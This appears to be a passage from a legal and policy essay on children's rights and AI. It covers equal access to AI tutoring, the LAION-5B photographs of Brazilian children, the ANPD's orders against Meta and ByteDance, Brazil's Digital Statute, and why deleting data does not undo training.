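The duty to poor children is less definite. Article 28 provides for equal opportunity, and paragraph 9 of the general comment calls on States to overcome digital exclusion, but neither requires a government to buy a particular product. A State would probably fall short if it knew of a tutoring program that produced lasting gains, could afford it, had nothing better to offer, and still left it available only to families who could pay. The evidence from Sierra Leone partly meets the first condition, but there is no follow-up yet to show that the gains last.

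A program that helps on average may still widen the gap between pupils. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already better at mathematics gained the most. Equal opportunity would then require extra help for the others, perhaps from a teacher who works with them while the rest use the software. However, *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI-supported mentoring helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when the design prohibited the AI from supplying answers and included clear safety rules.

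Human tutoring is the obvious alternative, and structured programmes raise scores by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, according to a review that Contractor and Reyes cite. At invented prices, a ministry with $1 million could provide AI tutoring to 5,000 pupils at $200 each, including a laptop and electricity, or human tutoring to 2,500 pupils at $400 each. If both gains lasted, AI would do more good in total. If half the gain from AI faded within a year and the gain from human tutoring didn't, human tutoring would be the better purchase. A government that must use its available resources as well as it can therefore needs the follow-up results before choosing.

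A rich State has less excuse for offering AI instead of a person, since it can usually pay for both. A poor State with too few teachers may reasonably start with AI. Article 28 gives richer countries a reason to help with the cost, especially if the supplier raises its price after a free trial. But paragraph 102 warns against digital products that make access to in-person education less equal. A ministry that sends laptops to a village school because it can't find a mathematics teacher should keep advertising the job.

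## Brazil: children's data, advertising and AI training

An education ministry can forbid its software supplier to train AI on pupils' work, but it can't stop other companies from copying pupils' pictures from the public web. In June 2024 the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators, contained links to identifiable photographs of Brazilian children. Some showed births, birthday parties, students giving a presentation at school or small children dancing in their underwear at home. Brazil has since passed one of the world's broadest laws on children's digital lives, but it doesn't expressly forbid developers to train models on children's photographs.

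### Privacy, exploitation and paragraph 42

Three articles of the Convention could apply to such training. Article 16 entitles the child to legal protection against interference with privacy, and it doesn't require proof of harm. Article 32 covers economic exploitation, but the specific measures it requires (a minimum age, limits on hours, penalties) all concern employment, so it is a poor fit for the copying of a baby picture. Article 36 covers other exploitation that is "prejudicial to any aspects of the child's welfare". A lawyer who relied on it would have to show that the child was worse off, which is hard when the picture is one of billions. When Human Rights Watch (2024) put its findings to the Committee that September, it cited articles 12, 16 and 34, but not 32 or 36.

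The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explains the right to privacy in paragraphs 67 to 78 of its general comment No. 25. Under paragraph 69, any interference with a child's privacy must have a basis in law and a legitimate purpose, use as little data as possible, be proportionate and respect the child's best interests. Paragraph 73 is the most relevant to AI training, because under it children's data gathered for one purpose should not be used for others. A mother who posts a picture of her newborn for relatives has a very different purpose from the maker of an image generator. But the Committee lists parents who share photographs among the threats to children's privacy, so the mother's decision to post doesn't settle what the child is entitled to.

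Paragraph 42 is much stricter. It calls for a legal ban on using digital records to profile or target children for "commercial purposes", with no exception for consent or for older teenagers. That is unusual in a document that otherwise relies so much on children's evolving capacities. The ban is defensible for advertising, since a seventeen-year-old loses little if a university advertises beside videos about exams instead of targeting her with a profile. But a literal reading of "commercial purposes" would also stop an online bookshop from suggesting the next book in a series that a child had been buying.

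The paragraph does not cover most AI training, because profiling means evaluating a particular person. A developer who trains an image generator on a girl's photograph is usually not trying to evaluate her.

### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch found 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states after examining less than 0.0001 per cent of the dataset's 5.85 billion images and captions, or fewer than 5,850 entries. These entries can't have been a representative sample, because scaling up the result would give an implausible total of at least 170 million pictures of Brazilian children. The investigation proves that the dataset contained such photographs and makes it very likely that there were more, but it can't show how many. In *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), Human Rights Watch counted children instead of photographs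 and reported 358 from Brazil and 362 from Australia.

Many of the children were easy to trace. The information attached to one picture of a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers gave both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. Many of the photographs did not seem to appear in ordinary online searches, and families had posted some of them years before LAION-5B existed.

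LAION, the German nonprofit that manages the dataset, confirmed the findings and removed the pictures from a new version. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photographs off the internet, and that doing so was the best protection. It is unreasonable to expect this of a newborn, and taking photographs offline wouldn't remove copies that developers have already downloaded.

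At least 85 girls in six Brazilian states have reported that classmates used AI to make sexual images of them from their social media photographs. Human Rights Watch argues that training on real children helps models to produce such fakes. It didn't show that the classmates' tools were trained on the 170 photographs, and a tool can make a fake of a girl from a single picture even if she isn't in its training data. Removing a child's photographs from a dataset therefore protects her from having them used in training, but does little to stop someone from making a fake of her.

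### The order against Meta

On 2 July 2024, three weeks after the report, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts on its platforms to train generative AI, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD objected that Meta had relied on its own "legitimate interest" as the legal basis, told users too little, made it hard for them to refuse and lacked adequate safeguards for children's data.

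The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users and give them a simpler way to object. It also could not train on data from the accounts of under-18s until the ANPD reached a final decision.

This rule about children's accounts protects what a fifteen-year-old posts herself, but it doesn't cover a baby who appears only in adults' accounts. Many of the pictures Human Rights Watch found were of this kind. The mother can object, but if she doesn't, nobody else does so for the child. Meta could protect these children by excluding every picture in which software detects a young child. The software would make mistakes, but wrongly excluding a picture of an adult would do little harm.

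### What the Digital Statute requires

Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent (ECA Digital) has been in force since 17 March 2026, according to the law firm Machado Meyer. The Statute covers digital products aimed at children or "likely to be accessed" by them, wherever the company is based (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025*, 2025). Brazilian law calls people under 12 children and those from 12 to 17 adolescents, so the Statute, like the Convention, protects people under 18.

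A product counts as likely to be accessed by children if they may well use it and find it attractive, can reach it easily, and face a significant risk to their privacy, safety or development from it. As under the British design code, the test doesn't depend on whom the company says it serves. Mozelli (2026), in *Nem apps para adultos escapam*, reports that under the ANPD's October guide even apps meant for adults can fall within the law.

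The main duties are these:

- Companies must set the most protective privacy options by default and design settings that prevent compulsive use.
- Services with pornography or other material barred to minors must check age reliably at each access, and may not simply ask users how old they are.
- App stores and operating systems must establish users' ages and be able to send other services an age signal.
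- The accounts of children up to 16 must be linked to a guardian's account.
- Services with more than a million registered child users must publish reports twice a year, including the results of their impact assessments.

The last duty is close to what the Committee recommends in paragraph 38, and much better for the public than California's confidential audits.

On advertising, the Statute follows paragraph 42 closely but stops short of it:

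| Practice | Paragraph 42 | Digital Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing advertisements for a girl of 13 from her viewing history | Ban | Banned |
| Inferring what to sell her from data about her friends | Ban | Banned |
| Reading her mood from her face in order to advertise | Ban | Banned |
| Using her history to pick videos that keep her watching | Ban, if the purpose is commercial | Allowed, within the rules on compulsive use |
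| Advertising football boots beside a football video, whoever watches | No ban | No ban |

The fourth practice matters most, because a company that can't sell targeted advertisements can still earn more by keeping a child on its service for longer. The Statute requires tools that let parents switch off personalised recommendations, but these protect only children whose parents use them. A complete ban on profiling, however, would also stop a music service from learning that a child likes the cello. Brazil's narrower ban is a reasonable way to implement paragraph 42, so long as the ANPD strictly enforces the rule on compulsive use.

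Sylwander says that the Statute refers explicitly to the general comment, but none of the Statute's first 40 articles does. The two texts are still strikingly similar, particularly in the bans on emotional analysis and on the use of group data, though the Committee's influence on the Statute is an inference from the wording.

A company that breaks the Statute faces a warning or a fine of up to 10 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil. The Statute also sets a limit of R$50 million per violation. If that limit applies to every fine, as the wording suggests, a group with R$2 billion in Brazilian revenue would pay at most 2.5 per cent of it for a single violation. The ANPD, which the government made the Statute's regulator by decree in 2025, can impose warnings and fines and write detailed rules, but only a court can suspend or ban a service.

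### How far the Statute reaches AI

The Statute mentions artificial intelligence only once, in a provision on parental controls that calls for regular expert review of AI tools. But its general duties apply to any chatbot that children are likely to use. The government then went further with Decree 12.880 of 2026, which bans manipulative practices that exploit children's cognitive vulnerabilities (Atlas Público, *Decreto institui Política Nacional de Proteção de Crianças e Adolescentes*). According to the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil (2026), article 11 requires chatbots to disclose that they are artificial and requires their providers to prevent behavioural manipulation, assess risks and adopt safeguards for children's development.

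In the hypothetical case of the fifteen-year-old and her AI companion, the message urging her to stay would probably be unlawful manipulation. The rule on linked accounts appears in the chapter on social networks, but its wording covers any service that children are likely to use. Her account might therefore have to be linked to a parent's, even though she is using it to discuss her parents' divorce. The Statute lets parents see how long she spends on the service and change her settings. It gives them no express right to read what she writes, and the ANPD should confirm that they have no such right.

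The Statute is harder to apply to training. If the companion's maker wanted to train its next model on her conversations, it would have to map the risks and write an impact report, because training isn't strictly necessary to run the service. Arguably, the "most protective" default setting also has to be no training at all. But these duties apply to products that children may use. Children don't use LAION-5B, and a laboratory that sells its models only to other companies could argue that children don't use its product either. For the photographs that started the Brazilian debate, children still depend on the general data protection law, which Human Rights Watch considered too weak.

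### What absolute priority adds

Article 227 of Brazil's 1988 Constitution, adopted a year before the Convention, requires the family, society and the State to guarantee children's rights "with absolute priority". The Statute builds on this rule and lists the "absolute prevalence" of children's interests as one of its foundations. The Ministry of Human Rights and Citizenship (2025), which published an English translation of the Statute, says that it gives effect to the constitutional principle online.

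The Brazilian rule goes further than article 3 of the Convention. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration", which other interests can still outweigh, whereas absolute priority means that the child's rights come first. If a company's interest in a better image generator conflicts with a child's privacy, the company can't prevail by showing that its product is very valuable. The Constitution also places the duty on society as well as the State, which gives prosecutors and courts a basis for applying it directly to companies. The Brazilian rule is compatible with the Convention because article 41 expressly preserves national rules that do more for children.

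Absolute priority resembles the "determining principle" that the Committee removed from its draft in 2021, and raises the same worry that a government could use it to justify scanning everyone's private messages. The Brazilian legislature anticipated this and provided in Articles 34 and 37 of the Statute that regulation may never lead to mass, generic or indiscriminate surveillance.

The principle is also less helpful when children's interests conflict with each other. The Statute counts privacy, access to information and meaningful access to technology as parts of a child's best interests. If recordings of some children would help a program recognise the speech of others with speech difficulties, a regulator can't decide whether to allow their use by putting children before adults. It has to weigh the children's interests against each other, as it would under article 3.

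### Enforcement so far

On 25 August 2026 the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for five violations. TikTok had processed children's data without a valid legal basis, both when they registered and when they watched videos without an account, and had done too little to prevent this. The fine punished conduct from before the Digital Statute, under the older data protection law, although *ECA Digital* (Claudio, 2026), an opinion article by the head of a security company, presents it as part of a new era under the statute. ByteDance had ten working days to appeal.

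The ANPD also ordered ByteDance to delete the data it had collected unlawfully, and approved a compliance plan. Accounts of under-16s will start with the strictest privacy settings, which only a guardian can relax. People in Brazil who watch without an account will see no advertisements, and TikTok will collect less data about them. These changes may well benefit children more than the fine does.

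Under the Statute itself, the ANPD began with monitoring. In June 2026 it started to examine how Apple, Google and Microsoft establish and share users' ages, according to TeleSíntese's *ECA Digital* (2026). The same month it started to examine 18 sites that account for 98 per cent of pornography traffic in Brazil, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD inicia fiscalização de sites pornográficos para verificar controle de acesso* (2026). This order is sensible because a few companies control most phones and a few sites attract most of the visitors.

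Other parts of the government then turned to AI products. In July a secretariat of the Justice Ministry recommended a formal inquiry into irregularities in AI toys (Araújo, 2026, *Brinquedos com IA podem coletar dados sensíveis e influenciar comportamento infantil*). In September the government singled out 13 AI companion apps, including Character.AI and Replika, over weak age checks, sexualised content and data collection (Franco, 2026, *Governo mira 13 apps de 'namorados de IA' por riscos a menores*). The technology industry fears that rival government bodies will weaken the ANPD, according to *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (Machado da Costa, 2026). This could also harm children, because a company that receives conflicting instructions can use one as an excuse to ignore another.

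### Why deletion comes too late

A developer trains a model by showing it examples and slightly adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. In a simplified form, one step is

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the current example. It depends on the current weights, which have been shaped by every example the model has already seen. Suppose a girl's birthday photograph is the thousandth example. Deleting the file afterwards does not change the weights. Even if the developer had recorded the adjustment made for that photograph and could subtract it, it would still have slightly altered every later adjustment.

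Only retraining without the photograph is certain to remove its influence. A developer can reduce the computation this takes by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate model on each. Deleting a photograph then means retraining only one of them, which takes roughly a twentieth of the computation. The combined system usually performs worse than a single model, and the developer has to plan for it from the start. Other "unlearning" methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the photograph, but an outsider can't easily verify that they have worked.

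How much this matters to the girl depends partly on whether the model can reproduce her picture. LAION was too confident when it denied that models trained on its dataset could reproduce personal data verbatim. In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION data. Most of those images appeared many times in the data, so the risk for a family photograph posted once is probably much lower, though not zero. People who have downloaded such a model can keep it even if LAION deletes images from its dataset.

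A regulator has several better options than deletion, depending on how early it acts:

| Stage | Possible order | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Stop, or exclude children's data, as the ANPD ordered Meta to do | The regulator has to learn of the plan in time |
| After training, before release | Test for copied images and retrain if there are any | Tests can miss some |
| After release | Block sexual images of children, and leave the data out of the next version | Doesn't reach downloaded copies |
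| Serious or deliberate violation | Destroy the model | May deprive many people of a useful product |

The last order has a precedent involving children. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the makers of Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected data from under-13s without their parents' permission. The companies had to destroy the data and the algorithms they had built with it. New York's chatbot law also allows a court to order this.

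Destroying a model makes sense if a company built it largely from children's data. It would be disproportionate for a general model trained on several billion pictures, of which a few hundred were unlawful, unless the model kept reproducing them. Neither Brazilian law expressly allows the ANPD to order a model destroyed, so it would have to argue that a model which can reproduce a child's picture still contains her personal data. It would be better for Congress to grant the power explicitly. The ANPD will also need engineers who can check what a company has done. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reports that the ANPD is setting up its own AI centre.

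### Innovation, identity checks and Brazilian Portuguese

Meta called the 2024 order a step backwards for innovation that would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. The ANPD let training resume within two months, but without data from the accounts of under-18s. Meta could still use most of its data, so the restriction was only an inconvenience, which the absolute priority of children's rights plainly allows.

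The objection that age checks make companies collect more data is more serious. In paragraph 68, the Committee lists mandatory identity verification among the practices that may violate children's privacy. The Statute reduces the risk by forbidding the use of the data for anything except checking age, and by relying partly on a signal from the phone.

Data Privacy Brasil (2026) recommends methods that reveal only the fact a service needs. With a "zero-knowledge" proof, for example, a phone can prove mathematically that its user is over 18 without disclosing a name, birth date or photograph. The group wants extra caution when estimating age from faces or behaviour, which can discriminate. In an earlier submission to the ANPD, it said the Statute should not lead to general blocking of children, excessive surveillance or further data collection (Data Privacy Brasil (2026)).

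When a mother and her 12-year-old son share a phone, even an accurate age check fails because it confirms only the mother's age. The Statute requires age measures to respect Brazil's varied social and economic conditions, so the ANPD should insist that services work safely on shared devices, for instance by offering a child profile that opens without a new account.

Developers also argue that a model needs local data to serve local people. A chatbot trained mostly on American English may misunderstand Brazilian slang or give a pupil in Recife examples about snow days. This is a good reason to train on Brazilian Portuguese, but adults have written a vast amount of it, and developers can license books, newspapers and teaching materials. Leaving out children's private photographs and conversations would barely affect how well the model handles the language.

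The argument is stronger for children's speech, which differs from adults', and for Brazil's Indigenous languages, which have little text online. A reading program for a seven-year-old who speaks one of these languages may need recordings of children. A university could make these recordings if the children, their parents and the community agreed. It could pay them for the data, remove the names and allow the recordings to be used only for educational software. A child could still withdraw before training began.
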